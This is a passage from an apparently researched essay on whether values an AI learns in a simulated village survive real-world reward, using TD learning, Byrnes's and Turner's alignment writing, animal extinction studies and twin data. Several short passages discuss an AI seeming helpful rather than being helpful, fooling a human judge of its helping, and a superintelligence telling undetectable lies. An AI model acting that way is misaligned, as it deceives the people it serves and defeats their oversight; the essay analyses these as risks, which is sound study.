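where R is the reward function, P(outcome) is the probability that helping leads to a particular outcome, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. So the average can fall because the reward function has changed or because the outcomes have.

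Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 whenever a stranger thanks it for helping, and everyone in the simulated village does. If only one real stranger in five says thank you, the average reward falls to 0.2. It also falls to 0.2 if every real stranger says thank you but the engineers have cut the reward for each thank-you to 0.2. In both cases, a textbook critic's estimate of the value of helping moves toward 0.2.

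The two cases can still lead to different outcomes. If the reward function is unchanged, the value can recover, because the AI might move somewhere people thank it more often. It might also learn which strangers are likely to thank it, or how to get thanks without doing much. If the engineers have changed the reward function, more thanks won't restore the old reward. The engineers can restore it, since they chose to change it, but they have much less control over how real people behave.

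Reward can also change because the AI understands something new. In a brain-like learner, the reward function responds to thoughts as well as to sights and sounds, so a new belief can trigger a reward in a scene that didn't trigger it before. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes people who regard bees as little machines until they read a blog post, or until their friends start caring about bees, and then they care too, although neither the bees nor the people's innate drives have changed. The village AI will learn many things that could change its rewards in this way, including that the villagers were software.

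A simulation may not reveal which reward function an AI has. Byrnes says in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* that brain-like learners with 1,000 different reward functions could develop 1,000 wildly different sets of desires but all act the same for a while, because things like knowledge and resources are useful for almost any goal.

### Helping strangers in four cases

If the AI has something like Sympathy Reward, and seeing a stranger safe and fed triggers it as often and as strongly in the real world as in the village, then the fourth premise is false and the value lasts. An AI with the same reward function but no upbringing would also move towards the same valuation once it had helped enough real strangers, so the village only gives the AI a head start. That could still matter a great deal if the alternative is an untrained AI that learns kindness by trial and error on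 real people.

It is hard to predict whether real strangers would trigger the same reward. Byrnes suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that humans have innate detectors for other humans, which respond to cues such as faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch. These detectors reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but responses to things in between vary a lot, and some people care about the feelings of flies. A detector that engineers had tuned to the block-shaped villagers of a Minecraft-like simbox might miss a real hiker with her hood up, or respond to a shop mannequin.

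The number of innate reactions also matters. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes loosely estimates that humans have about 30 separate social reactions and guesses that Cannell would say about 5. If Byrnes is right, a simulated villager could differ from a real person in many more ways that affect reward.

In another case, the reward function stays the same, but real strangers trigger it less often. As well as Sympathy Reward, Byrnes proposes an "Approval Reward", which people get from thinking that someone they like or admire feels good about them. Suppose the AI gets 0.4 when it sees that a traveller is safe, and another 0.6 when the traveller thanks it. In the village both always happened, so helping was worth 1. If only one real stranger in five thanks the AI, helping is worth 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. If carrying on to market is worth 0.5, the AI still helps. But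 real strangers also tend to leave before anyone can see whether they arrive safely. If the AI sees a safe arrival only half the time, helping is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32, so the AI goes to market.

These numbers are for a critic that gives helping any stranger the same value. A more capable critic would learn to tell strangers apart. Helping one who says thank you would still be worth 1 (when the AI can see that they're safe), and helping one who doesn't would be worth 0.4, less than going to market. So the AI would go on helping people who looked likely to thank it, and walk past the others.

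The problem could get worse, because an AI can earn thanks by seeming to help without actually helping. Byrnes expects an AI that wants approval to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, since people's immediate reactions depend on how it comes across. For the same reason, seeming helpful would presumably be easier to learn than being helpful.

Sympathy Reward has its own weakness, because it is negative when the AI thinks about someone who is suffering. Byrnes says people constantly decide, without quite noticing, whether to empathise with another person or shut them out, depending substantially on which feels better. If real strangers are more miserable than the villagers were, and harder to help, the AI might learn to avoid thinking about them, even with the same reward function it had in the village.

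The argument is strongest when the engineers used an extra reward that exists only in the simulation. Suppose the AI got a reward of 0.8 from the village records for each traveller it helped, and only 0.2 from seeing the traveller safe. Once the records are gone, TD learning predicts that its valuation of helping will fall geometrically to 0.2. An AI with no innate reward for helping might, surprisingly, keep the value longer than this one under Byrnes's switch model.

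Engineers could test for this before graduation by withdrawing the extra reward and seeing whether the AI keeps helping over the next few thousand meetings in the village. If it stops, it would probably stop outside the village too. If it keeps helping, something else in the village is supporting the value, and the engineers would need to find out what that is and whether the real world has it.

They could also try to carry the extra reward over to the real world. But the real world has no village records, so a person or program would have to judge whether each stranger had really been helped, and an AI could try to fool that judge.

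The last case looks the most promising for a simulated upbringing. The reward comes from the AI's own thoughts, such as pride in being helpful, so the AI can still receive it in the real world. If the 0.6 in the example came from pride instead of thanks, helping would still be worth 1 among strangers who never thanked the AI, provided it could see that they were safe.

### Does pride need an audience?

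Byrnes traces pride to Approval Reward. Suppose Bob's friends admire people who know about wine. When Bob talks about wine, he sees that his friends are pleased with him, and he finds this rewarding. Later, just imagining how pleased they would be feels good too. In time he thinks of himself as a wine connoisseur and is proud of it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this route "person-first" because the pride starts with the people Bob admires. He contrasts it with a "desire-first" route, in which Bob innately loves wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and then takes pride in being like them.

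Leaving the simulation would probably affect the two kinds of pride differently. If the AI is proud of helping because the villagers admired helpers, its pride depends on whom it admires, and that could change once it leaves. Byrnes points out that parents can't stop their teenagers from coming to admire dreadful people. He thinks engineers could do better, because they could choose whose approval an AGI cares about. Pride that grows out of an innate liking depends less on whom the AI is around, because the liking is in the reward function. In Byrnes's favourite example, an innate dislike of confusion leads you to admire people who explain things well, and then to take pride in your own honesty and clarity.

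It is less obvious what innate liking would lead to pride in helping strangers. Byrnes suggests that everybody learns from experience that compassionate people are good to have around, and that this turns into pride in being compassionate. The village AI could learn this if it sometimes needed help. A very powerful AI in the real world might have little use for anybody's compassion, and its pride would then lose this source of support.

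Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether pride can last without real feedback. He went back and forth on this for a long time, and in the same post he presents the problem as a dialogue between a pessimist on one shoulder and an optimist on the other.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, which works only if getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A powerful enough AI could think of lies that nobody could ever detect, and nothing would hold it back. So Approval Reward can make people cooperate when they have similar power and can shame each other, but it can't make a superintelligence be nice to humans.

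The optimist replies that Approval Reward also makes people proud of their virtues, whether or not anybody finds out about them. People can care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody motivated in this way tries to brainwash that figure into liking them.

The pessimist says that may work for a while, but in the long term people need real experiences of winning approval and of getting caught. They become irrational or behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had a lot of power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that even if humans need occasional feedback, the need might come from an adjustable setting in the brain that engineers could change in an AGI.

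The pessimist doubts this because of what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". The dilemma concerns a system that trains an AGI's gut reactions by labeling things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. If the system keeps supplying labels forever, new technologies will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops, the AGI will keep learning about the world, and its old reactions will gradually lose their original meaning. On this view, pride without any feedback would drift even if nothing opposed it. The optimist agrees not to pursue the question further.

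But the optimist has another point, also from introspection. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but it hardly bothers him to annoy someone by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident that he's right. So fear of disapproval doesn't explain his honesty very well. He seems to care about being honest and correct, which are part of his self-image.

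Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that this "only happens in a certain kind of setup". That seems fair, though there isn't much evidence on either side. Lee is a poor test, because the pessimist is worried about the absence of feedback, and a prime minister who has to win elections gets a lot of it. The observations about lying are one man's thoughts about his own motives, and he has lived among people all his life. They show that someone can be honest when no one is checking, but not how long his honesty would last if no one ever checked again.

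Later in the post, Byrnes says that if he has to choose a side of the dilemma, he mostly favours continued updating, since that is how humans live. An AGI built that way would satisfy the first premise of the argument, and its pride, like any other value, would last only if real-world reward kept supporting it.

### The child who ate too many sweets

If the village AI stops wanting to help strangers, one could say that it lost a value or that it found out what it had wanted all along. Byrnes argued about this with a reader in an online discussion, using the example of a child who loves sweets, eats too many and feels sick.

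The reader said that the child values sweets for their own sake. But after the child has felt sick a few times, its tastes start to shift towards healthier food. The reader concluded that the desire had served the child's health from the start, even though the child didn't know it.

In Byrnes's version of the story, the child's brainstem used to give reward for eating sweets, so the thought of eating lots of them acquired a positive valence. Then the child overate, the brainstem sent negative reward, and the learning algorithm lowered the valence. The child had been right that it wanted sweets, and then an innate system edited the desire. Byrnes pictured this system as a small demon and said that part of being wise is anticipating what the demon will do.

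The reader accepted this mechanism but thought the two accounts were compatible. He compared the child to somebody who buys a burrito from a dubious stall and regrets it for the next four hours. The buyer's mental picture of the burrito was misleadingly appealing, and an accurate one would have removed the desire. He thought it would be a mistake to resist every such correction.

Byrnes cared about an AI's current desires because it could act on them before they changed. If an AI wants to wipe out humanity today and releases plagues tomorrow, its regret the day after won't undo the harm. The reader was less worried, because he expected an AI to resolve its conflicting desires before it became powerful enough to do that much damage. He also thought a smart AI would avoid destroying things it might later value.

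The two accounts predict the same valuations for the village AI, so no experiment on its behaviour alone would tell them apart. They differ over whether the change is an improvement, which depends on the reward function. A child who stops liking sweets can reasonably be said to have learned something, because feeling sick after overeating is a fairly good guide to what is bad for the body. But programmers wrote the AI's reward function. If they mistakenly gave too little reward for helping people who don't say thank you, an AI that "discovers" it never cared about those people has only learned the programmers' mistake. Whether a value lasts under real reward therefore doesn't by itself show whether it is a good one.

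### If the AI isn't pursuing reward

In an influential 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes the common assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. He argues that reward works more mechanically, by chiselling grooves into the agent's cognition. If an agent gets reward for picking up rubbish, the training strengthens whatever circuits helped it to recognise rubbish, walk towards it and put it away. The agent becomes disposed to pick up rubbish, but it may have no interest in reward itself. Turner adds that we shouldn't read reward as a statement of how good an outcome is.

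Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, which holds that a person's values consist of many learned pieces, or shards. Each shard formed because certain thoughts and actions led to reward, and it becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. Shard theory suggests that the village AI would leave the simulation with a shard for helping strangers. It is unclear why the AI would give this up just because the reward has stopped.

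Much of this is compatible with the argument for fading. The five premises don't require the AI to pursue reward, or even to know what reward is. TD errors adjust the AI's valuation of helping whether or not it cares about those errors, just as overeating changed the child's tastes although the child had no interest in its brainstem. And if simulated reward shapes an agent, real reward will keep shaping it after graduation. Turner's point that reward doesn't measure goodness also fits Byrnes's account of the sweets.

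A real conflict arises when behaviour doesn't depend directly on the critic's valuations. Turner later clarified that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a world model. They adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. With these methods, an established habit can last far longer than the valuation that goes with it.

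Suppose one adjustable number, θ, sets the village AI's chance of helping, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and that the AI starts out helping 98 percent of strangers. In the real world, helping brings a reward of 0.2 and going to market brings 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the standard policy-gradient rule changes θ by this much on average at each meeting:

average change in θ = 0.1 × p(1 − p) × (0.2 − 0.5)

When p, the AI's chance of helping, is close to 1, the factor p(1 − p) is tiny, because the AI almost never goes to market and so rarely learns that the market is better. Its chance of helping would take about 1,900 meetings to fall to a half, whereas an AI that simply picked the option with the higher valuation would switch after about ten. If neither option brought any reward, the average change in p would be zero, so the AI would tend to keep helping out of habit.

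The fifth premise, that what the AI wants depends on its critic, is therefore weaker for an agent that runs on trained habits. One participant in the wider debate about Turner's claim agreed that training would, in theory, gradually remove a tendency it never rewarded, but said that "there's no such thing as convergence in the real world". An AI that helps well over a thousand strangers before its behavior changes has done a lot of good, and somebody might retrain or replace it long before then. Its habit would still be fading, though, and an AI running at high speed in many copies could get through 1,900 meetings quickly if the copies shared what they learned.

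Brain-like AGI should be more exposed to re-fitting than Turner's model-free agents. It chooses plans by their valence, so a drop in valence affects its next decision. Byrnes broadly accepts Turner's point for learners of this kind, but would weaken it to say that they won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

A different critic of Turner's essay doubts that human values come only from reinforcement learning. He finds it hard to explain people's fear of death, or how much they want their children to succeed, as the product of innate reward, and says much else goes on in human brains. This is a problem for both shard theory and Byrnes's theory, which trace human desires back to innate reward. Byrnes calls his theory a conjecture, and says the reward function has an outsized influence on people's goals but isn't the only thing that matters. If some values have another source, they might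 last without reward. But to use that source in a simulated upbringing, engineers would have to know what it is and how to build it.

Turner could also be wrong in the opposite direction. Some researchers think that a sufficiently smart, model-based agent would come to care about reward itself, unless its designers took great care to prevent it. If so, the village AI would have helped travellers only to get reward, and its kindness would be even less secure. It could stop helping as soon as its world model predicted that helping real strangers wouldn't bring enough reward, without first having ten disappointing meetings.

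## What happens to old valuations in animals when reward changes?

Nobody has built the village AI, so the nearest evidence about what would happen to its kindness comes from animals. A rat learns that a lever brings food, then an experimenter changes what the lever brings, and the rat keeps learning. If brains use TD learning, the rat's old valuation should move towards the new reward with each experience, and its behaviour should change accordingly.

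### Do dopamine neurons signal the TD error?

The main evidence that brains work this way comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which send signals to the striatum, a region that helps select actions. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the activity of these neurons in monkeys with the TD error. When a monkey gets an unexpected drop of juice, the neurons fire in a burst. Once it has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire at the light instead and barely respond to the juice. If the juice does not arrive, their firing dips below its normal rate when it was due.

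A TD error would follow the same pattern. It is positive for juice that the critic didn't predict, about zero for juice that it did, and negative when predicted juice is missing. The light produces a positive error because it comes without warning and raises the estimate of what will follow. The dip matters most for re-fitting because negative errors lower old valuations. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) also cites evidence that dopamine changes the connections from cortex to striatum in the directions the theory requires.

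Several recent experiments challenge this reading, many of them from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group of 19 mice had 50 trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and another 19 had 6 trials a day, 600 seconds apart. The mice with short waits needed 94 trials on average to learn, and the mice with long waits needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials with short waits and 3.6 with long ones. Waits of 30 and 300 seconds gave a similar ratio, and when the tone predicted a shock, tripling the wait cut the number of trials needed to a third.

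In TD learning, the step size α can take any value, so it could grow in proportion to the time between rewards, but the theory doesn't explain why it should. If unlearning follows the same rule, which these experiments didn't test, meeting ten times as many strangers a day wouldn't make an AI with a brain's learning algorithm lose its kindness ten times faster.

Burke and colleagues explain their result with a theory called ANCCR, in which animals learn by looking backwards. Each time a reward arrives, the animal checks what came before it, and so learns what share of rewards the tone preceded. It then works out how likely the tone is to bring reward by Bayes' rule:

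P(reward after tone) = P(tone before reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* supports the same theory with a different signal, the gradual rise in dopamine that sometimes occurs as a reward approaches. In that experiment, the rise depended on the time between trials, a dependence that TD models don't obviously predict.

Qian and colleagues, however, found that rewards with no cue before them weaken the response to an old cue more than rewards that follow a different cue, which they took to show that animals learn by looking forwards. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) reply that animals partly lump together cues that lead to the same reward, which would protect the old cue when another cue comes before the reward. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that ANCCR doesn't itself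 include this assumption. They also point to a result that is hard to explain with TD learning. When Burwell and colleagues eliminated the dopamine dip after a missing reward, animals stopped responding sooner, although on the TD account the dip teaches them to stop.

Like the dispute over the cortex, this one limits what engineers can infer from animals about a machine that learns from TD errors, but it does not change how the machine learns.

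### Does extinction remove the old value?

In extinction, an experimenter teaches an animal that a tone brings food or a shock, then keeps playing the tone with nothing after it. The animal responds less and less, and may stop altogether. This decline looks like the curve that TD learning produces when the reward is zero.

The Rescorla-Wagner model, an older error-correcting rule much like one-step TD learning, implies that the response falls because the animal unlearns the association. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes this idea as widely rejected, because the response can come back without retraining. It often returns after a delay (spontaneous recovery), and it can also return after the animal receives the food or shock by itself (reinstatement) or goes back to the place where it first learned (renewal). Mark Bouton, who did much of the work on these effects,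 concluded that extinction creates a second memory that competes with the original.

So the village AI might stop helping strangers after a year of small rewards, then start again when it visits a place that resembles its village.

Error correction can produce a little of this if the critic's features include the surroundings. Suppose the valuation of helping is the sum of two weights, one for strangers and one for the real world, which start at 1 and 0. Each disappointing meeting lowers both weights equally, so when their sum reaches the real reward of 0.2, the weights are 0.6 and −0.4. Back in the village, the real-world weight doesn't apply and helping is worth 0.6 again. But the AI also spends time in the real world without meeting strangers. If nothing bad happens then, −0.4 is too low, and TD errors push it back towards zero. The next meetings with strangers then disappoint again, and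 over time the weight for strangers falls to 0.2 while the real-world weight returns to zero.

A model needs a further assumption to produce a lasting recovery. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* proposes that the place where extinction happens acquires a negative weight that decays with time, so the old fear returns. If so, spontaneous recovery should be weaker when the test takes place somewhere else, but the paper's authors knew of no study that had tested this.

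In latent-cause models, by contrast, the animal guesses which of several hidden situations it is in and keeps a separate prediction for each. When food stops coming, it decides that the situation has changed and learns a new prediction, while the old one stays intact in case the old situation returns. An AI leaving a simulated village would have good reason to decide that its situation had changed. On this account, a sudden move to the real world could preserve the valuation it learned in the village better than a slow transition, though the AI would make little use of that valuation elsewhere.

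To test these ideas, Jeong and colleagues played mice two tones, A and B, and gave them sugar after each one half the time. They extinguished the response to tone A by various methods, then played both tones without sugar, and finally restored the original rewards. If the mice relearned quickly, some of the old memory must have survived.

| How the mice unlearned tone A | How fast they relearned it |
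|---|---|
| Tone A without sugar | Within a few trials |
| Tone A without sugar, mixed with tone B, which still brought sugar half the time | About as slowly as the first time, and 40 percent never did |
| The same mixture, but with dopamine neurons suppressed for 5 seconds whenever sugar arrived | Quickly |
| Five days of tone A without sugar, then days of tone B with sugar half the time | More slowly than tone B |
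| Tone A without sugar, then sugar with no tone before it | Slowly, and the same was true of tone B |

Playing tone A without sugar suppressed the mice's response but left the memory in place. Giving sugar without tone A seems to have erased the memory, even when the sugar came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to the tone. Latent-cause models predict that the old memory should have been protected by then. ANCCR predicts the loss, because each reward that arrives without tone A lowers the proportion of rewards that the tone precedes. Similar procedures slowed relearning when the outcome was alcohol or a shock.

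The result seems to conflict with reinstatement, in which food or shocks by themselves bring back an extinguished response. ANCCR could explain both. The first few rewards raise the animal's estimate of how common rewards are, so the tone seems promising again. As more rewards arrive without the tone, the memory linking them to it weakens. Whether rewards without the tone revive or destroy its old value may therefore depend on how many the animal receives.

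An animal that learns this way could lose a value without revisiting the situation it concerns. If the village AI used the same algorithm, rewards for its office job could erase its memory that helping strangers led to reward, even if it never met another stranger. This contradicts the visit condition, under which a table of valuations keeps every entry the learner doesn't revisit.

The evidence for such erasure is still new. *Memory erasure* is a preprint from the laboratory that developed ANCCR, and one of its tests had a different result from an earlier experiment with pigeons. One latent-cause model could also explain the difference between the mice in the first two rows of the table, though it couldn't explain the results for mice with suppressed dopamine neurons. The return of extinguished responses is much better established and doesn't depend on ANCCR.

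### When the outcome is no longer worth having

An experimenter can also leave a reward available but make the animal stop wanting it. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, they gave the rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until the rats refused the pellets. They then let the rats press the lever again but delivered no pellets, so the rats couldn't learn from experience that pressing led to food they no longer wanted.

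After moderate training, these rats pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets. A plain TD learner would start the test pressing just as much whether or not the pellets had been devalued. It would have corrected its valuation of the pellets, but its valuation of pressing would stay the same until pressing led to a pellet again. The rats apparently combined what they knew about the lever with what they now thought of the food.

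After several times as much training, the rats kept pressing about as often as those that still liked the pellets. Psychologists call this a habit, as opposed to goal-directed behaviour, which changes with the current value of the outcome. Experiments haven't always reproduced the effect of extra training, but evidence from brain damage supports the distinction. Millidge and colleagues note that damage to one part of the striatum eliminates the flexible response to devaluation.

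Similarly, the village AI has met thousands of travellers and may walk over to a stranger before weighing whether to help. But a rat that received the hated pellets for pressing would presumably come to press less, just as the policy-gradient learner with a strong habit of helping would eventually go to market.

Another experiment shows that dopamine itself can respond to a change in a reward's value without a new pairing of cue and reward. Rats learned that one lever brought food and another brought sugar. The experimenters then let them eat their fill of one reward while depriving them of the other. Millidge and colleagues report that on the first trial afterwards, the rats' dopamine response was lower for the lever that brought the reward they were full of. The rats had not received that reward from the lever since their meal, so TD learning could not yet have updated the lever's value.

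### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge produced a more dramatic reversal in 2013. Whenever one lever slid into the cage, a rat received sugar solution directly into its mouth, and whenever another appeared, the rat received extremely unpleasant salt water. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and avoid the salt lever.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with aldosterone and furosemide, drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation. The rats had never been short of salt before, but when the salt lever appeared again, they approached it at once, before tasting any salt in their new condition.

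A plain TD learner would have needed several tastes of the salt to value the lever positively. Suppose its valuation of the salt lever is −1, salt now brings a reward of 2, and α is 0.1. The valuation rises to −0.7 after one taste and passes zero on the fourth. With no tastes, it stays at −1 and the rat keeps avoiding the lever.

Earlier experiments gave similar results. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had learned to associate a bitter or sour taste with salt. Once they were short of salt, they sought out that taste even when it came without salt. Dopamine neurons change their response to salt too. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, their activity fell below baseline when a rat with normal sodium levels tasted salt. After sodium depletion, it rose higher than it had for sugar.

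According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Frederick Toates had already suggested the idea behind these studies in the 1980s. He proposed that the attraction of a learned cue depends on the animal's present bodily state as well as on past learning. Food cues, for example, appeal more to a hungry animal. The salt experiment shows that even a bodily state new to the animal can turn an aversion into an attraction.

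A world model could explain the result. If the lever makes a rat think of salt, and its innate circuits respond favourably to that thought when its body needs salt, the rat could revise its plans without having to taste any. Byrnes describes a model-based learner that could do this. Millidge and colleagues wanted a simpler explanation, partly because animals with no cortex, such as fruit flies, also adapt their behaviour to their bodies' needs.

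### One value for each kind of reward

Their reward bases model keeps separate valuations for different kinds of reward, such as food, water and salt. Each kind of reward rᵢ has a weight mᵢ, which depends on the animal's current needs. The total reward is

r = Σ mᵢrᵢ

A separate critic learns to predict each kind by the ordinary TD rule:

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + α[rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)]

When the animal has to choose, it combines these estimates with its current weights:

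V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

In the salt experiment, the salt critic learns that one unit of salt follows the lever, so its estimate is 1. If a normal rat gives salt a weight of −1, the lever is worth −1. If salt deprivation changes the weight to 2, the lever is immediately worth 2, although the critic's estimate is still 1.

With constant weights, the reward bases model settles on the same total values as plain TD learning. The two differ only when the weights change. Millidge and colleagues simulated the salt experiment with both, and only the reward bases model reproduced the immediate approach to the salt lever.

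Millidge and colleagues designed the model to handle this kind of change and gave it a hardwired salt critic, so its success is less impressive than it sounds. The model also takes the weights as given. The researchers suggest that the brain might set the weight on salt by the gap between the body's current salt level and its ideal level, which would let a rat value salt correctly the first time it ran short. Their simulation shows that a simple mechanism is sufficient, but it can't show that rats use this mechanism instead of a world model. The researchers say that brains may well use both.

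Millidge and colleagues looked for independent support in recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which chose between different amounts of juice and banana. If every neuron signals the same overall TD error, they should all respond similarly to the monkey's two favourite rewards. But 7 of the 19 responded differently to value depending on whether it came from juice or banana. Most seemed to signal a mixture of errors about both. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems right for 19 neurons from a single animal.

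The basic model also had trouble explaining some experiments on learning. Fish that first met a stimulus when hungry later preferred it to an equally palatable alternative, while fish that first met it when full showed this preference much less. To account for this, Millidge and colleagues make learning depend on need as well. In the revised rule, the step size for each critic is αmᵢ², so a critic learns nothing when its need has a weight of zero and four times as fast when that weight doubles. A stimulus met during strong need can therefore keep a higher value after the need has passed.

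The village AI that got 0.4 for a traveller's safety and 0.6 for thanks could have a separate critic for each, with those numbers as the weights and both estimates starting at 1. If only one real stranger in five says thank you, the thanks critic's estimate falls to 0.2 over dozens of meetings, and the weighted total falls gradually from 1 to 0.52. If the engineers instead cut the weight on thanks from 0.6 to 0.12, the total falls to 0.52 immediately, without any new meetings. Restoring the weight would bring the total back to 1 just as quickly.

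So a change in what the learner needs or cares about can alter its valuations much faster than TD learning can, but it still has to learn about changes in the rewards available in the world. This mechanism works only for rewards that are weighted sums of kinds the learner already tracks. Designers could use a more general method called the successor representation, which learns which situations tend to follow which and can revalue them under any reward function. However, it needs far more memory; in a 36-square grid with three kinds of reward, it stored 1,296 numbers, compared with 108 for reward bases.

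### Avoidance with no shocks

In 1953 Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne reported experiments in which dogs learned to jump a barrier to escape or avoid an electric shock. Dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had ended. A dog that jumped promptly at the warning signal got no shock whether the equipment was on or off, so it had little chance to learn that staying put had become safe.

This is an example of the visit condition, but lack of information may not be the whole explanation. *Avoidance learning* describes an experiment in which Solomon and colleagues permanently turned off the shock equipment after dogs had learned to jump, then repeatedly sounded the buzzer. Repeating the buzzer without a shock usually reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping. This was a problem for the theory that fear of the buzzer drives each jump.

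An actor-critic learner can keep jumping to avoid a bad outcome after its critic has stopped predicting one. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* relates such learners to the older theory that animals first learn to fear a signal and then learn what relieves the fear. The actor can learn from an improvement in the critic's prediction, even if no reward arrives.

Suppose the warning signal has a valuation of −1, the safe side has a valuation of 0, and jumping gives a reward of −0.05. With no discounting, the first jump produces a TD error of −0.05 + 0 − (−1) = 0.95. This positive error strengthens the habit of jumping and raises the signal's valuation. With α at 0.1, that valuation is −0.14 after 22 jumps and −0.06 after 44. The prediction of harm has almost gone, but no jump has produced a negative error that would weaken the habit. The moment when the shock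 used to arrive keeps its old negative valuation, because the animal always jumps first and never experiences that moment without a shock.

An old valuation can even teach an animal a new behaviour. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then stopped the shocks and simultaneously made it possible to jump to safety. Although there was no longer a shock to avoid, the rodents learned to jump sooner and sooner over the next 20 trials. The avoidance lasted for many trials but eventually decayed, and after 270 trials the rodents were waiting past the time when the shock used to come.

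An aversion that the village AI learned in simulation might similarly lead it to find new ways of avoiding the same thing in the real world. That would be useful if the aversion was to stealing, but less so if the AI had learned to fear a harmless kind of person, because its skill at avoiding them would keep it from learning that they are harmless. The decay in the rodents suggests that neither aversion would be permanent if the AI occasionally hesitated for long enough.

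### What this means for the village AI

The simple account correctly predicts that an animal will usually respond less to a cue that has stopped bringing reward, provided it keeps encountering the cue. It predicts the speed of this change much less reliably. A change in bodily need can reverse a preference before the next trial, while a successful avoidance response can last for hundreds of trials after the threat is gone.

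The animal results also suggest that an AI's behaviour is an unreliable guide to its critic's current valuation. If the village AI stopped helping strangers, it might still retain some of what it learned in the village, and a familiar setting or a few rewards might bring the behaviour back. If it kept helping, it might be acting out of habit, even if real reward no longer supported its kindness. To tell a value from a habit, engineers would need to vary the surroundings and the reward, or inspect the critic directly.

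## Do people keep the values they were brought up with?

Leaving home is something like the village AI's move. Children grow up in a small world where a few adults praise and punish them, then enter a larger one and go on learning. Most parents hope their children will keep the values they were taught.

Byrnes doubts that values last just because parents taught them, so he prefers "continuous learning" to "learn-then-get-stuck" as an account of growing up. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he accepts that patterns could get stuck in principle, but he thinks adult life often disrupts them. People move house, change jobs and fall in love, so they try many ways of living at least briefly, including some that their childhood hid from them or made unappealing, and then keep the ones that feel right.

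One of Byrnes's reasons is rapid cultural change. He writes that almost everybody in the United States used to oppose gay marriage and now almost nobody does. A sizeable minority still oppose it, but the shift was large and quick. In *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025), he adds that most American women stopped breastfeeding within a single generation in the mid-twentieth century. A culture can clearly abandon what its children were taught, but we can't tell from these examples how many individuals changed, because opinion also shifts when old people die and younger people with a different upbringing replace them.

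Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* describes one that lasted ten years. Genes and environment both helped keep people's political views stable, but the environment was the main cause of changes.

Byrnes's other main reason is that parenting affects how children think and behave, but the effect fades when they grow up. He states this from memory, and the best-known evidence for it concerns personality. In a 1990 study he cites, for example, identical twins raised apart had personalities almost exactly as similar as those of identical twins raised together. Religious and political values are a better test, because many parents try to pass them on.

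### How much of a religious upbringing is left at 33?

Behaviour geneticists attribute the differences between people to genes, the shared environment and the non-shared environment. The shared environment is anything besides genes that makes children from the same home more alike, such as their parents' religion or the neighbourhood. The non-shared environment is everything else, including chance friendships and careless answers on the questionnaire.

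Twins make it possible to estimate these parts. Identical twins share all their genes and their home, while fraternal twins share their home and about half of the genes that vary between people. Let A be the share of the variation that comes from genes and C the share that comes from the shared environment. If the effects simply add up, the correlation should be A + C for identical twins and ½A + C for fraternal twins. Therefore

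C = 2 × (fraternal correlation) − (identical correlation)

Koenig, McGue and colleagues (2005), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness*, studied 273 pairs of male twins from Minnesota, who were 33 on average. Each man answered nine questions, such as how often he prayed and how important faith was in his daily life. He answered each one twice, once for the present and once for when he was growing up.

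For their youth, the correlation was 0.69 for identical twins and 0.59 for fraternal twins, so the formula gives a C of 0.49. For the present, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.42, and C is 0.22. The researchers' fuller model, which fits both sets of answers together, gives a steeper fall:

| Source of differences | Share in youth | Share at 33 | Typical size in youth | Typical size at 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
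| Shared environment | 56% | 18% | 4.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Genes | 12% | 44% | 2.0 points | 4.8 points |
| Everything else | 32% | 38% | 3.2 points | 4.4 points |

The last two columns convert the shares into points on the 30-point questionnaire, using the spread of scores that Koenig and colleagues report. Measured in points, the home's influence fell by less than a third, much less than its share did. The men differed more from each other at 33 than they had in their youth, so the home's share of the differences shrank partly because other influences grew.

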